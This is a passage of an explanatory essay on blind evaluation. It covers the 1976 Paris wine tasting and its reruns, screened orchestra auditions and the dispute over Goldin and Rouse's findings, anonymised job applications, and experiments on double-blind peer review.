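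These tasters were not professional judges, and the Paris panel did far better than chance at separating some of the wines. The nine judges gave the last-placed white, David Bruce, an average of under 5 points out of 20. A panel can be good at spotting a wine that most people dislike and still be unable to choose reliably among four that most people like.

### What a price does to a glass of wine

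The Paris judges never marked the same wines with the labels showing, so we cannot tell from the tasting how much the names would have changed the marks, however plausible Spurrier's fear of faint praise may have been.

In 2008, Plassmann and colleagues tested how a wine's stated price affects people's enjoyment of it. Goldstein and colleagues report that participants in the study tasted what they believed were different wines at different prices, but some of the glasses held the same wine. People reported more pleasure from a wine when they thought it cost more, and brain scans showed the same pattern. The scans make it less likely that participants were only being polite about an expensive wine.

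A 2006 beer experiment by Lee and colleagues helps to show when such information affects judgment. They added vinegar to ordinary beer and told one group of drinkers about it before they tasted the beer, and another group after tasting but before rating it. The group that knew beforehand rated the beer lower. Both groups knew about the vinegar when they gave their ratings, so the difference must have arisen while they were drinking. This is close to Asch's argument about quotations.

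Goldstein and colleagues hid the prices at 17 tastings in the United States in 2007 and 2008, where 506 volunteers tasted from a selection of 523 wines costing between $1.65 and $150 a bottle. Neither the volunteers nor the servers knew anything about a wine except its colour. The volunteers rated each wine as bad, okay, good or great before discussing it and could not change the rating afterwards, a precaution that would have helped in Paris. The data set has 6,175 ratings.

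On average, people liked the more expensive wines slightly less. If one wine cost ten times as much as another, tasters without wine training would be expected to rate the more expensive one about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. The 12% with some training, such as a sommelier course, would be expected to rate it about 7 points higher, though the evidence for a positive effect in this group was weak. Price and training together explained only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings.

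Price is not a reliable measure of quality, so these results don't show that the trained tasters were right or that the others could not appreciate good wine. Critics help set the prices of famous wines, and people who take wine courses learn to value what critics value. Goldstein and colleagues leave open whether the trained tasters acquired their preferences through training or already had unusual palates. Either way, an expert's blind rating may be a poor guide for an untrained drinker choosing a bottle for dinner.

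### The same wines again

Supporters of Bordeaux objected that the French reds needed more time in the bottle, but Californian reds still came first in later tastings, when the wines had aged longer. At a blind tasting in San Francisco in January 1978, Stag's Leap came first again, ahead of two other Californian reds and Mouton. In 1986 Spurrier arranged a rerun of the reds in New York. Clos du Val, eighth in Paris, came first, and Stag's Leap was sixth. For the thirtieth anniversary in 2006, panels in London and Napa both put Ridge Monte Bello first. In the panels' combined scores, Californian wines took the top five places and Mouton was sixth.

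The winner kept changing, but it was Californian each time. The tastings were not fully independent, since they used mostly the same wines and later tasters knew the 1976 result. Wines also change with age, so a different winner in 1986 does not prove the Paris judges wrong. Still, the pattern did not depend on a single tasting. The wine-education site Bevinars quotes the lawyer and wine writer Robert Benson as saying in 1976 that earlier comparisons of French and Californian wines had often ended in much the same way.

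Stag's Leap has done less well in critics' ratings of other vintages. Gergaud, Ginsburgh and Moreno-Ternero followed up their work on voting rules by collecting critics' ratings of the ten reds for vintages from 1968 to 2021. Stag's Leap beat the average for Californian wines in only one of the 27 years with data. After they adjusted for the quality of each region's vintage, it ranked eighth of the ten, and Haut-Brion, Léoville Las Cases, Mouton and Ridge ranked highest. The economists conclude that either the judges overrated the 1973 wine or the winery had an exceptional year. Their data cannot show which explanation is right, because a winery's 1995 wine differs from its 1973. Critics also often know which wine they are tasting, so their ratings may partly reflect the prestige that Spurrier had tried to remove.

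In the 1976 tasting, the four French reds finished second, third, fourth and sixth, so the result did not show that California made better red wine than Bordeaux. If the order were random, the French reds would do at least that well about one time in twelve, which makes the result weak evidence that they were the stronger group. De Nicoló finds that the French and Californian whites had the same average rank.

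The tasting supports the narrower claim that expert French tasters could not reliably rank leading French wines above leading Californian ones without seeing the labels. A few clear counterexamples are enough to overturn the belief that French wines always win, even if the exact ranking is mostly noise. The tasting did not show that Stag's Leap was the best red there, because its lead depended on who judged and which voting rule was used.

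### The Judgment of Davis

For the fiftieth anniversary, statisticians and wine scientists designed a new competition with these problems in mind. According to the UC Davis Robert Mondavi Institute's *Vine to Mind 2026* (2026), producers from California, France, South Africa, Chile, Argentina and elsewhere entered nearly 300 wines. Two rounds of blind judging in late April reduced them to 12 Cabernet Sauvignon-based reds and 13 Chardonnay-based whites. On 18 May, sixteen critics, sommeliers, educators and winemakers judged these finalists in the university's sensory theatre, while ticketed guests rated the same wines separately.

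At a workshop that morning, the finance professor Philippe Masset divided a wine score into quality, the taster's own perception and use of the scale, the conditions of the tasting, and noise. This is close to the four-part model described earlier, but with the conditions of the tasting in place of the response to the source. The tasting was designed to address several of these factors. The judges tasted the wines in random order, so a favourable place in the sequence was less likely to decide the result. The organisers compared ranks instead of average marks, so that a judge with widely scattered marks could not dominate. They also calculated confidence intervals to show which differences between wines were larger than chance would produce. In Paris, such intervals would have shown that no single red was a clear winner.

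Ranks still don't record how strongly a judge preferred one wine to another, as Cicchetti objected. Open entry stops one merchant from choosing the contestants, but it leaves the choice to producers, and a famous château has little to gain by entering. The results are therefore weak evidence of which country makes the best wine. Ranks and intervals also can't show whether a judge would give the same wine the same place twice. To test that, the organisers would need hidden duplicates like Hodgson's.

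A Burgundy from Domaine Dujac did well among the whites, as did wines from Australia, South Africa, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The clear favourite among the reds was "ai", a Californian wine from Kenzo Estate, which came top with both the judges and the guests. Goldstein and colleagues' results suggest that experts and the public would agree less than this, but the guests had bought tickets to a wine symposium and probably knew more about wine than most people.

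## Did screens in orchestra auditions help women get hired?

Before 1970, women made up less than 10% of the players hired by leading American orchestras. By the 1990s they made up about 35%. Over the same period, most of these orchestras began to hear candidates from behind a screen. In *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse tried to find out how much of the rise came from the screen. Some musicians had played for one jury behind a screen and for another in full view, so Goldin and Rouse could compare the same person's results under both conditions.

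### How a screened audition works

An orchestra with a vacancy advertises it and asks applicants for a résumé and often a recording. Candidates then play live, usually in three rounds. A committee of orchestra members hears the preliminary round and can advance any number of players. Many orchestras hold a semifinal next. The music director joins the committee for the final, which usually produces one winner.

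In a screened round, a heavy cloth or a room divider hides the player from the jury. Each candidate has a number, and only the personnel manager knows which name goes with it. Some orchestras roll out a carpet so the jury can't hear a woman's footsteps. Where there is no carpet, the manager may ask a woman to take off her shoes and make the sound of footsteps himself. Candidates may not speak or wear perfume, according to New Music USA's *Eyes Wide Shut*, and even a cough can reveal their sex.

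Musicians told Goldin and Rouse that committee members who try to identify a candidate by playing style are usually wrong. Each candidate has five to ten minutes to play short excerpts that the orchestra has chosen.

Screens cover only part of the hiring process. In Goldin and Rouse's sample, orchestras used them in 84% of preliminary rounds and 78% of semifinals, but only 17% of finals. Fang and O'Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, describe a 2014 audition at the Metropolitan Opera Orchestra. Of the 208 people who sent résumés, 67 played in the preliminary round, so about two-thirds had dropped out before anyone played behind a screen. Winners often also have to play with the orchestra for a trial period, without a screen. In 1980 the Munich Philharmonic chose the trombonist Abbie Conant in a blind audition, but its director, Sergiu Celibidache, later forced her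 into the second chair, and she fought a 12-year legal battle.

Orchestras adopted screens mainly for reasons other than helping women. Nobody knows why the Boston Symphony Orchestra began using one in 1952. In the 1960s and 1970s, according to Fang and O'Flaherty, musicians and their unions promoted screens to limit the power of music directors, who had hired and fired as they pleased. Complaints of racial discrimination were another reason. At the end of the 1960s, two Black musicians, Earl Madison and J. Arthur Davis, accused the New York Philharmonic of rejecting them because of their race, and Madison complained that it had not used a screen. The city's human rights commission rejected their claims about permanent jobs but found discrimination in the hiring of substitutes. The critic Anthony Tommasini, in an article Artdaily reprinted as *To make orchestras more diverse, end blind auditions*,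 credits this ruling with prompting many orchestras to adopt screens.

### The same musicians, seen and unseen

Goldin and Rouse obtained confidential audition records from eight orchestras, dating from the late 1950s to 1995. Their analysis covers 7,065 musicians and 588 audition rounds, or 14,121 "person-rounds" when each musician is counted once per round played. They also used concert programmes from eleven orchestras to identify 1,128 players who joined between 1970 and 1996. These rosters show whom the orchestras hired, but not who else applied.

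In auditions with a screen in every round, women's success rate was 2.2 percentage points below men's. In the other auditions, it was 0.6 points above. This simple comparison suggests that the screen hurt women, but Goldin and Rouse suggest that screens encouraged more women to audition, including weaker players. Women's average success rate could then fall even if the screen helped every woman. This is plausible, but Goldin and Rouse admit in a footnote that they could not show that the pool of applicants had changed in this way.

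The researchers dealt with the problem by using individual fixed effects, a statistical method that compares each musician's results across auditions. This controls for anything about a musician that stays the same from one audition to the next, such as talent or training. They could then see whether the same women did better behind a screen than without one. They also subtracted any change among men, in case juries let more people through in screened rounds. The estimate of the screen's effect comes only from musicians who played both with and without one.

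In preliminary rounds that led straight to a final, women who had auditioned both with and without a screen advanced in 32 of 112 attempts with it (28.6%) and 18 of 93 without it (19.3%). Men advanced 20.2% of the time with the screen and 22.5% without it. The women's rate was 9.3 percentage points higher with the screen and the men's was 2.3 points lower, a relative gain of 11.6 points for women.

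The table gives Goldin and Rouse's estimates after adjusting for the year, the size of the round and several other differences. A positive number means the screen helped women relative to men. The last column counts the person-rounds of musicians who played that type of round both with and without a screen.

| Round | Effect on women relative to men (percentage points) | Standard error | Person-rounds |
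|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal | +11.1 | 6.7 | 639 |
| Preliminary, followed by a semifinal | −2.5 | 25.1 | 55 |
| Semifinal | −23.5 | 13.3 | 223 |
| Final | +33.1 | 18.1 | 67 |

An estimate is usually called statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. None of these estimates meets that standard. Goldin and Rouse call the effects in the first and last rows significant, but those effects meet only a looser standard that accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm.

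The result for the final round comes from very few people, so one more win or loss would have changed the estimate a great deal. Women who had played finals both with and without a screen won 4 of 17 attempts behind a screen and 2 of 23 without one. Men won none of 12 attempts behind a screen and 2 of 15 without one.

In the semifinals the screen seems to have hurt women, who advanced in 38.5% of screened attempts and 56.8% of unscreened ones. Goldin and Rouse found the same pattern across periods, instruments and orchestras, so they did not dismiss it as chance. They suggest that some committees wanted more women in the final and could favour them only when they could see who was playing. If so, the screen blocked a preference for women in the semifinals, while preventing discrimination against them in another round.

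The comparison of musicians who auditioned both with and without a screen also has a weakness that a larger sample of musicians would not fix. All of its unscreened preliminary rounds came from one orchestra, so any peculiarity of that orchestra could look like an effect of the screen. To address this, Goldin and Rouse combined all the rounds from three orchestras that had changed their policy, and compared the same musicians at the same orchestra before and after the change. The screen's advantage for women shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 3.9.

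Across all auditions, full screening raised a woman's chance of being hired by an estimated 0.6 percentage points relative to a man's, after adjustment, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Fewer than 3% of candidates win, so the estimate is compatible with screens more than doubling a woman's chances or eliminating them.

In the rosters, screens were associated with a 7.5 percentage point increase in the probability that a new player was a woman. Since women's share of new hires had risen by 25 points, Goldin and Rouse attribute 30% of the rise to the screen. But the 7.5-point estimate is not statistically significant either.

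The rise is hard to explain by screens alone. Among the orchestras in the study, Boston had screened its preliminary rounds since 1952 but still hired few women before 1970. Its finals were unscreened, so the music director could still turn women down. Cleveland had no screened rounds, but its share of women also rose greatly. Something else must have helped, such as changing attitudes or a larger supply of trained women. In the audition records, women's share of candidates grew from 33% in the 1970s to 39% in the 1990s.

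### How the 50% figure spread

The abstract of Goldin and Rouse's 1997 working paper, *Orchestrating Impartiality*, made much stronger claims than the abstract of the published version. It stated that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%, and her chance of winning the final "by severalfold". It attributed between 30% and 55% of the rise in women's share of new hires to blind auditions, and mentioned no uncertainty.

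The 2000 abstract omits these numbers. It acknowledges that some estimates have large standard errors and one persistent effect goes in the opposite direction, but concludes that "the weight of the evidence" favours the screen. The article's conclusion still includes the 50% and the "severalfold" increase, next to a warning about statistical significance. The 50% matches the difference between 19.3% and 28.6% in the preliminary rounds without a semifinal, and does not describe a woman's chance of getting a job.

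Later writers often misreported the study's figures. *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2019), a set of recommendations for astronomers, described the 14,121 person-rounds as more than 14,000 individuals, which doubles the number of musicians. The 2020 version reported 30% of the increase in women's share as a 30% increase. Critics made mistakes too. Hot Air (2019), a conservative blog, said the study claimed that orchestras with blind auditions were 50% more likely to hire women.

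### The criticism of 2019

Jonatan Pallesen, a Danish data scientist, criticized the study in *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* (2019). He pointed out that men did relatively better in blind auditions in the raw data, and that the samples of musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen were too small to support any conclusion. He found one p-value below 0.05 in the main table, 0.042 for finals. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. To correct for the table's having at least eight tests, Pallesen multiplied the value by eight and got about 0.33, which is far from significant.

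Multiplying by eight is too strict, because the eight columns are four rounds, each analysed twice. But a result that depends on six women's wins in finals is not strong evidence. Pallesen is less convincing when he reads the raw data as a weak sign that screens help men. He concedes that different women may have applied to blind auditions, and that is enough to explain the pattern.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, broadly agreed with him and objected to "making a big deal about point estimates when the standard errors are so large", quoted in Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra*. Christina Hoff Sommers of the American Enterprise Institute then brought the criticism to a wider audience in the *Wall Street Journal*.

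Flam (2019), in *Can blind auditions help women succeed?*, replied that noisy data do not prove that the screen had no effect or that orchestras did not discriminate. She had interviewed Goldin, who said the disputed figures came from musicians who had applied to both kinds of audition. *From the Archives*, a post on Graph Paper Diaries by a blogger who had raised similar doubts in 2017, objected to claims that the study had "fallen". Nobody had found fraud or a failed replication, and the critics had taken all their evidence from the paper itself. Gelman also said that the paper was open about its limits.

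Both replies are right, but they support a weaker claim than the famous one. The study gives modest evidence that the screen helped women in the preliminary rounds of auditions that had no semifinal. It does not establish a severalfold gain in finals, and the estimate that screens caused about a third of the rise in hiring could easily be far too high or too low. Prejudice against women did exist. Goldin and Rouse quote the conductor Zubin Mehta as saying, "I just don't think women should be in an orchestra." Yet while Mehta was conductor of the New York Philharmonic, its finals had no screen and about 45% of the players who joined were women.

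Better statistical methods alone can't settle whether screens helped women get hired, because so few musicians in the records played the same round both with and without a screen. The rosters are public, but other researchers can't check the audition results because Goldin and Rouse had to promise the orchestras confidentiality.

### Asian musicians

Fang and O'Flaherty reconstructed most of the roster data and used it to study Asian musicians, whom they identified by surname. They wrote to the orchestras to ask when each had introduced screens, and could match eight of the eleven to their dates. They compared each orchestra with its own past, after removing changes that affected all orchestras in a given year.

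When an orchestra used screens, its share of Asian players was 0.57 percentage points higher (standard error 0.14), or about half a player in an orchestra of 100. That is a large change for the period, because few of these orchestras had more than five or six Asian members even in recent years. In a separate analysis of new hires, orchestras hired about four times as many Asian musicians when they used screens.

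The results for Asian candidates are statistically much stronger than those for women, but without audition records, Fang and O'Flaherty cannot tell whether Asian candidates became more likely to win or more of them applied. They argue that even a rise in applications could reflect less discrimination, because auditions are expensive and musicians may skip them if they expect unfair treatment. This is reasonable, but if screens also drew more applicants, their effect on juries is harder to isolate.

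The timing also fits poorly with screens as the cause. The share of Asian players began to rise around 1985, but eight of the ten orchestras that adopted screens had done so by about 1981. It takes 25 to 30 years to train an orchestral musician, so the rise may instead reflect a new generation reaching the top orchestras in the 1980s. The yearly adjustment accounts for this only if the new players reached every orchestra at the same rate. Finally, an orchestra's membership hardly changes from year to year, so treating each year as separate evidence, as the membership analysis seems to do, makes the result look more certain than it is.

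### Should the screens come down?

In July 2020 Tommasini, then the chief classical music critic of the *New York Times*, argued that orchestras should end blind auditions because they get in the way of racial diversity. Why Evolution Is True's *In view of continuing racial disparities, should orchestras eliminate “blind” auditions?* (2020), a reply to his article, quotes his figures from a 2014 study, in which 1.8% of players in top orchestras were Black and 2.5% were Latino. Tommasini wanted auditions to take "fuller account" of "artists' backgrounds and experiences". If several finalists play almost equally well, a committee that could see them might choose the one who would make the orchestra more diverse, with little loss of musical quality.

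The principal cellist of the Louisville Orchestra answered him in The Spectator's *Don't end blind auditions*. The cellist had led an audition in 2019 in which many friends applied, and defended the screen as a powerful protection against bias. A committee that can see candidates can favour an underrepresented musician, but also a friend or a former pupil. *Eyes Wide Shut* argues against blind auditions, but even its author thinks a screen once saved her. A concertmaster who had not taken her seriously in a coaching session called her a "great artist" after she won his orchestra's audition.

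A screen may encourage more Black musicians to apply if they expect it to make auditions fairer, but even a perfectly fair audition can only choose among the people who turn up. If 2% of equally good candidates are Black, about 2% of the winners will be Black. Goldin and Rouse could identify candidates' sex from their first names but not their race, so their records do not show whether Black musicians are disadvantaged in the audition or long before it. Removing the screen would change the result most if many Black musicians were auditioning and narrowly losing.

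Orchestras can also pursue diversity without removing the screen. They already see names and résumés when they decide whom to hear, and in most finals they see the players. They can invite a promising musician straight to a semifinal or final, as they have long done for players they know to be good enough. Tommasini's proposal would mainly change the early rounds, where committees have the least time to consider anyone's background.

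Lebrecht (2024), in *It's time to change orchestra auditions*, complained that the Minnesota Orchestra had demanded demographic data from candidates, and asked why it needed the data if its auditions were blind. One good reason would be to find out who applies and who gets through each round. The personnel manager could withhold the data from the jury, as managers already do with names.

### Anonymous job applications

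Employers have tried to copy the screen by removing names from job applications, and there are good reasons to expect this to help. In a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, described in the astronomers' recommendations, applicants with white-sounding names had to send 10 résumés to get a callback, while those with African-American-sounding names had to send 15. Fang and O'Flaherty cite a Canadian study in which large employers were 20% less likely to seek an interview with applicants with Asian-sounding names, and small employers were 40% less likely.

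Yet in some trials, anonymity has hurt the people it was meant to help. In 2017 an Australian government team published a trial in which more than 2,000 public service managers chose candidates from résumés, some of which hid the applicant's sex. Women were less likely to make the shortlist when their sex was hidden. Sommers's explanation, quoted in Reason, is that many senior managers knew about past discrimination and were already giving women a mild preference. This resembles Goldin and Rouse's explanation for the semifinals. But people may be more careful to favour women in a study than in real hiring.

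Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon reported in 2015 on a French trial with real vacancies, in which the public employment service randomly sent firms either anonymous or ordinary résumés. Firms were less likely to interview and hire minority applicants when the résumés were anonymous. All the firms had volunteered, and those that discriminated had little reason to join, so the trial probably included many that already treated minority applicants well.

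The French researchers also suggested that a name can change how an employer interprets the rest of a résumé. Suppose a manager with no prejudice against any group normally takes two points off for a long gap in employment. If the name shows that the applicant belongs to a group that local employers often turn away, she may blame the gap partly on discrimination and take off only one. Without the name, she takes off both points, and the applicant does worse. If the gap really was due to discrimination, the anonymous score is also less accurate. This is less of a problem in an audition, because the jury judges a performance it has just heard instead of a record of past opportunities.

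Blinding can hide useful information about ability too. *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts* (Droege, 2019) models this trade-off mathematically. In the model, an employer biased against women chooses between holding a blind audition and asking for CVs, which reveal both sex and ability. Applicants then decide whether to take part and how hard to prepare. A talented woman has little reason to prepare if she expects the employer to reject her anyway, so a very biased employer gets better performances by choosing a blind audition. If the bias is slight, the women who gain from blinding are the weaker ones, whose CVs would have counted against them. When luck has a large enough effect on performance, a single audition reveals less about ability, so a blind audition is no longer sure to be better even for a very biased employer.

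Before hiding names, an employer can test how they affect its managers' judgments by giving the managers identical applications under different names, as in the crossed experiments on texts. Anonymity should help minority applicants if the managers mark them down, but will probably hurt them if the managers make allowances for them. Offering anonymity only to employers who ask for it is likely to miss many of the firms where it would help most.

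## Does hiding authors' names make peer review fairer or more accurate?

Goldin and Rouse could find only a few musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen. A journal can run a better test by sending the same manuscript to many reviewers and showing the authors' names to only some of them.

### Two early experiments

In 1982 Peters and Ceci reported an experiment in which they sent twelve published psychology papers back to the journals that had first printed them. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Northern Plains Center for Research. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports that only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. The journals rejected eight of the nine papers that went through a full review, often for serious flaws in method.

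The rejections suggest prejudice against obscure institutions but don't prove it, because Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison. The papers might have been rejected the second time anyway. If a journal rejects 80% of submissions purely by luck, it will reject at least eight papers out of nine about 44% of the time. Real verdicts can be almost that random. Rothwell and Martyn later found a group of reviewers who agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. When the organisers of NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees, the results implied that a second round of selection would keep only 38% to 64% of the accepted papers.

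In an experiment at the *American Economic Review* between 1987 and 1989, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, reproduces her acceptance rates for four tiers of institutions. Blinding made little difference in the top tier (28.2% with names, 29.5% without) or the bottom one (7.1% and 6.2%), but it lowered acceptance rates from 20.9% to 13.4% in the second tier and from 15.0% to 10.1% in the third. Foreign authors and those outside universities also did better with their names showing, the opposite of what simple prejudice against outsiders would produce.

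### One paper under a famous name and an unknown one

Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute who had 42. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used this paper to measure the prestige effect. The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to review it, and the authors kept it off the internet until the experiment ended so that nobody could look it up.

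In three of the five groups, the invitation named no author. Reviewers in these groups then received a manuscript that named Smith, Inoua or no author.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

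Showing Smith's name lowered the share of reject recommendations by about 26 percentage points compared with showing no name, and showing Inoua's raised it by about 17. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although every copy had the same data and conclusions.

In the other two groups, the invitation named an author. Of the people who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named no one and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name before agreeing judged the paper less harshly than those who first saw it on the manuscript. Among reviewers who knew before agreeing, his disadvantage compared with an anonymous author was no longer statistically significant. A journal that names authors in its invitations may therefore treat little-known authors less badly than the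 table suggests.

The experiment can't show which reviewers were right about the paper. Even reviewers who saw a name had incomplete information, because the paper had two authors and nobody saw both names. The experiment also used only one paper, whose two authors differed extremely in fame, so the effect is probably smaller for most authors.

Okike and colleagues had already found favouritism of this kind in medicine in 2016. They wrote a fake study of communication during surgery and named two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. Of the 119 reviewers who assessed it, those who saw the names were significantly more favourable. The manuscript contained five deliberate "subtle errors", according to Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016), so the more favourable reviews were not obviously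 more accurate.

### Famous authors at a computer science conference

Tomkins and colleagues studied 500 submissions to WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. They assigned each paper two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Among papers that the blind reviewers rated equally, those with a famous author had 1.63 times the odds of a favourable review from a reviewer who could see the names. The odds were 1.58 times as high for papers from a top university and 2.10 times as high for papers from a top company. If a paper without a famous author had a 30% chance of a favourable review, an equally rated paper with one would have a 41% chance.

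This comparison depends on blind scores being a good measure of quality, but the scores of two blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) shows how such noise can make fair reviewing look biased. If famous authors write better papers on average, and blind reviewers give a 6 to both a famous author's paper and an unknown author's paper, the famous author's paper is more likely to have deserved a 7 and been scored too low by chance. A fair reviewer will tend to prefer it because it is better, but the analysis will count that preference as bias. In simulations with no bias, the test could report bias half the time or more, when it should have done so at most 5% of the time.

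Reviewers had also bid for the papers they wanted to review. Those who could see the names bid for fewer papers (19.9 on average, against 24.9) and favoured papers from top universities and companies, so the two groups may have differed in how much they liked or understood a given paper. Stelmakh and colleagues conclude only that the test could not establish bias, not that the reviewers were unbiased. They recommend comparing the two groups' verdicts directly instead of using one group's scores as a measure of quality.

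### Trials at journals

The journal *Functional Ecology* ran its trial on real submissions. According to *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year trial* (2023), the British Ecological Society's announcement, authors submitted 3,739 anonymised papers, and 1,432 went out to reviewers. The journal added a title page with the authors' details to a random half of the submissions and left the rest anonymised.

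*Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias* (Fox, 2023) reports on the trial, which Fox led. Authors from richer countries received higher scores and more invitations to revise their papers when reviewers knew who they were. Authors from poorer countries did about equally well either way. Blinding therefore narrowed the gap by removing an advantage that authors from richer countries had. Authors from poorer countries still benefit if a journal has a limited number of places, because their competitors' scores fall. Blinding did not change how women did compared with men, and women did at least as well as men under both systems.

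Editors in the trial could still favour certain authors, even when reviewers didn't know their names. In *Editors are biased too*, Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data and found that editors were more likely to invite revisions of high-scoring papers when the first author was a man from a highly developed country. They propose triple-blind review, which would also hide authors' names from editors.

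IOP Publishing, a large publisher of physics journals, estimated that enforcing anonymity would take an extra 1,878 hours of editors' time a year. It decided instead to encourage authors to remove their names, without checking whether they had. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*, studied 156,015 submissions to the publisher's 57 journals. Because 49 of the journals adopted the policy on different dates, the researchers could compare changes at journals that had adopted it with changes at journals that had not.

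Authors anonymised 22% of papers under the new policy. Among papers that went to reviewers, the acceptance rate rose by 5.6 percentage points for first authors with no previous citations and fell by 4.6 points for those with 1 to 100 citations. It also fell by 2.2 points for the most cited authors, though that fall could be due to chance. The policy had no significant effect on which papers editors initially sent to reviewers, which is reassuring because editors could see the names throughout.

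An average rise of 5.6 percentage points is large given how few authors hid their names. Smirnova and colleagues estimate that, if anonymity alone caused the rise, hiding the name raised an uncited author's chance of acceptance by about 19 points. Journals did not adopt the policy at random, so something else may have contributed.

When anonymity is optional, a lower acceptance rate for anonymous papers doesn't show that anonymity hurts, because authors who choose it may differ from those who don't. When the Nature group offered the choice, authors submitted 12% of papers anonymously, and the journals accepted 25% of these, compared with 44% of the others. But authors from the least prestigious institutions chose anonymity about three times as often as those from the most prestigious. *Peer review trends in six fisheries science journals* also reports higher rejection rates for double-blind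 submissions at every journal it compares. Optional blinding may even lead reviewers to assume that an author who hides their name has no reputation to show.

### How much of the difference is noise?

In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (2025), Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues had more than 100 reviewers assess 530 submissions to the annual conference of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. Each submission got at least three single-blind reviews and three double-blind ones. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems.

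Most of this disagreement may come from chance differences between reviewers rather than from the names, since two blind panels would also have chosen different papers. In a similar experiment at Cosyne, a neuroscience conference, Uchida found that switching from single-blind to double-blind scores would have replaced 30% of the accepted papers. Chance differences between reviewers accounted for about 25 of those 30 percentage points.

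Names affected the reviews in Pleskac and colleagues' study, though not always to the benefit of established authors. Single-blind reviewers, who could see the names, favoured papers with more senior coauthors, but also those whose first author was a PhD student or research scientist. They rated papers by Asian first authors lower than papers by white first authors. Papers with male first authors scored slightly higher than those with female first authors under both systems, and the gap was larger under double-blind review. However, papers with a higher proportion of male coauthors did worse under double-blind review.

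If a gap remains when reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, the name itself can't be the cause. The gap may come from the paper's quality, topic or style, or from the reviewers' guesses about the author. Reviewers who could see the names may also have made allowances for women, as the Australian managers seem to have done with job applicants. Whether removing such a preference is fairer depends on whether it was making up for an earlier disadvantage.

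Pleskac and colleagues still favour double-blind review. According to UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025), they suggest combining it with a lottery among the best submissions, since reviewers can't reliably rank those.

### Do blind reviewers choose better papers?

Hiding names could make peer review fairer but still lead to worse papers being chosen, if names help reviewers make good predictions. Uchida tested this by randomly assigning 245 reviewers to either see the authors' names or not. Each of 657 submissions went to two reviewers from each group, and Uchida counted citations five years later. The reviewers read a two-page summary instead of the full paper, so they had good reason to look for clues in the names.

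On a ten-point scale, reviewers who saw the names gave students about half a point less than more senior applicants. Blinding removed more than 60% of this gap. If the conference had used only the single-blind scores, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to be accepted than other applicants. With only the double-blind scores, the difference would have been about one percentage point.

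The two sets of scores predicted citations equally well. In both, a paper that reviewers ranked ten percentiles higher was about 2.6 percentiles higher in citations. Uchida's estimates generally rule out a loss of more than five citations per accepted paper from blinding. The average submission had about 26 citations, so a modest loss remains possible.

Names did give reviewers some information about quality, since papers from the top 20 institutions averaged about 33 citations and papers from lower-ranked ones about 20. But blind reviewers also gave higher scores to papers from top institutions, so the summaries must have revealed part of the difference in quality. Reviewers also used names for more than predicting citations. Uchida attributes most of the penalty for students to reviewers' expectations about things like how engaging the talk would be, and some of it to mistaken beliefs about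 the quality of students' work. A conference may reasonably care about good talks, but Pleskac and colleagues found that neither the authors' characteristics nor the reviewers' ratings predicted the quality of talks at the conference they studied. Reviewing with and without names predicted later publication about equally well.

Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021) make a stronger case that blinding improves accuracy in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* They studied ICLR, a machine-learning conference that switched to double-blind review in 2018. Scores fell for the most cited third of authors, but this did not significantly change whose papers the conference accepted. Papers it rejected in 2018 received fewer citations over the next two years than those it rejected in 2017, which suggests that blind reviewers were better at spotting weak papers.

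The comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment because other things changed between the two years. The share of papers that authors posted online after the conference's decision rose from 12% in 2017 to 55% in 2018. Sun and colleagues decided that this shift made citations of accepted papers too hard to compare, and it could have affected the rejected ones too. They also acknowledge that blind reviewers may be harsher on unusual ideas, since a well-known author's name can persuade reviewers to take a chance on them. Such ideas often take longer to attract citations.

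Citations may partly reflect an author's fame, so if blind reviewers predict citations as well as reviewers who see the names, they may be better judges of the work itself. Replication (whether other researchers get the same result when they repeat a study) would be a better test of accuracy, but none of these three studies measured it.

### When reviewers know the authors anyway

In the ecology trial, about 60% of the blinded reviewers said they knew or suspected who the authors were. About 90% of their guesses were at least partly right. They recognised authors from the research site, the species, the methods and the references.

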